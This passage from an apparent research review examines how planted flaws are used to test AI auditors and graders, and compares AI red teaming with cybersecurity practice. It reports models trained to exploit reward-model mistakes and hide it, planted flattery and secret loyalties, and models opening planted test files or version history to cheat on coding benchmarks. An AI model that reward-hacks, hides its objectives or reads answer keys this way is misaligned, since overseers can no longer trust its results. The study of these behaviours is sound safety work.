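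This advantage is smaller for work that is hard to grade. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many programs may pass a task's tests, some better designed than others. An essay has no single reference solution, and a tester learns much less from reading a reward model's billions of weights than from reading a test file.

### Planting flaws to test the testers

Security teams use known attacks to test their alarms. AI researchers have similarly planted flaws in models to test the people and programs that audit them. They have also planted flaws in graders.

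*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group trained a model on invented documents about 52 specific mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these mistakes and to hide this. The model also began exploiting the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

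Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the objective, and the team that could only send it messages did not. The extra access probably helped, but four teams are too few to separate its effect from differences in skill. All three successful teams relied on finding the few training documents that described the mistakes. A model that picked up a bad objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

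In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models. An AI investigator chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue. With that tool, it succeeded in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and most of its benefit disappeared when that training also penalised confessions. The same investigator's measured success could therefore vary widely with how the behaviour was planted.

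EleutherAI's djinn, a set of coding problems with planted exploits, later grew to 1,200 problems. Each kind of exploit has its own grader with one deliberate hole, and a stricter grader has none of those holes. A program that passes the weaker grader but fails the stricter one has probably used the exploit. In an earlier version, however, many of these programs were honest attempts with bugs, which passed because the researchers had accidentally given the weaker graders too few tests.

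Roth and colleagues planted the reference solution and the tests in all 89 tasks of a revised version of Terminal Bench. They put these files in a folder called "admin", with a note describing its contents, and logged every access. When given no warning, GPT-5.6-Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of its attempts. A general instruction to avoid unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the same instruction.

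The log reliably shows that a model opened a file, but not whether it tried to deceive anyone. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so at the end and offered to redo the work without them. The log also misses any exploit that doesn't touch the folder, so Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound on reward hacking.

How often a model cheats also depends heavily on which exploit the researchers plant. Roth and colleagues compared four models on several benchmarks. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least often on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and a model can pass only by ignoring the instructions.

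These experiments measure how often models cheat, but auditors could also use them to test their own methods. Roth and colleagues released all 2,225 recorded attempts. A developer could have an AI judge read the attempts without the log, then count how many of the logged accesses the judge missed.

### Why natural flaws may be harder to find

The clearest evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with both planted and natural bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. In the 16 programs from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs but none of the 50 previously reported natural bugs. In a tool for reading network traffic, they found 59 of 76 planted bugs and none of 28 natural ones.

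The planted bugs were mostly close to the program's main path, the code that runs on many ordinary inputs. The usual method was to follow a working input through the program and add bugs along the way, so a fuzzer that started with similar inputs soon came near them. The natural bugs tended to be farther from the main path. They had also gone unnoticed in released software for some time, and easier bugs had probably been found in that time.

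Planting can leave traces in AI models too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after training on a narrow subject. The difference revealed the subject even when the models read unrelated web text. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI investigator with this information was more than 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, so a habit that a policy picks up over a long and varied training run may be much harder to detect this way.

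Hints also make planted exploits easier to find. Djinn's problems contain clues, such as fake error messages, that let a model work out how to cheat. Natural flaws can come without clues, though some are as easy to find as a planted folder. For example, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents in a coding run used the project's version history to find the reference solution.

An auditor who misses a fairly obvious planted exploit will probably miss subtler natural ones too. Finding every planted exploit is weaker evidence of the auditor's ability, because they may still miss the natural ones. A developer could test auditors more fairly on an old version of a grader whose natural flaws people have since found and fixed. Tu and colleagues did something similar with the 24 problems that experts had already corrected in biology tasks, although an AI auditor might have seen such corrections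 in its training data.

### Does cybersecurity practice carry over?

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming should be a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Several of them work at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which has a long history in computer security. Their best argument is that attackers use the weakest part of a system, whether it is a model or ordinary software. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described scanning the surrounding system or agreeing on terms with its owner. The argument applies to graders too, because a team that only tested whether an AI judge recognises bad answers would never find a settings file that marks every test as passed.

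They also want AI researchers to adopt the security field's practices for reporting flaws. In one of their examples, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A similar reporting system would help when several developers buy the same flawed training task. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA similarly tells AI evaluators to "avoid reinventing the wheel" after four decades of software testing.

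In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six AI red-teaming exercises and about 100 research papers, and found no consensus on what red teaming was, who should do it or what to report. Some testers with little time kept attacking the same area because it was easy. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. The exercises still had some use because developers tried to repair what the testers found, though outsiders often couldn't tell whether the repairs were good enough. Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

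People who want a separate practice for AI argue that AI differs too much from other software, and that borrowed rules could impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Google Cloud describes attacks on AI as closer to deceiving people than to traditional security exploits, which work the same way every time. Many AI flaws have no known fix. For example, researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, but have made little progress in preventing it.

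Sinha and colleagues reply that security engineers also live with flaws they can't repair, such as Spectre, by blocking known exploits and adding other safeguards. This is a good answer for a company that can put ordinary software around an unreliable model. It is less convincing for a reward model, because training keeps searching for exploits that the safeguards miss.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, also want AI developers to learn from cybersecurity, but they think penetration testing and fuzzing are too narrow. They want red teams to question a project before anyone builds it, starting with whether it needs AI at all. For a grader, the equivalent would be to ask whether a program can judge the task. In the Terminal Bench task on secure deletion, for example, a securely deleted file looked the same as one deleted in the ordinary way.

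Whether security practices carry over seems to depend on the kind of grader. A test suite is ordinary software, so isolation, limited access and retests work much as they do on a network. Reward models and AI judges fit Google Cloud's description better, and testers need many attempts to learn how often an attack on them works.

The advice to build profiles of likely attackers applies less well to either kind of grader, because the developer already has the attacker, the policy being trained, and can run it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that security work on insider threats may be relevant when the AI itself is the adversary. The policy resembles a dishonest employee more than an outside attacker, since it has legitimate access and a task to do. But training tends to make a policy repeat any exploit that earns it an unusually high score, whereas an employee may cheat once and stop.
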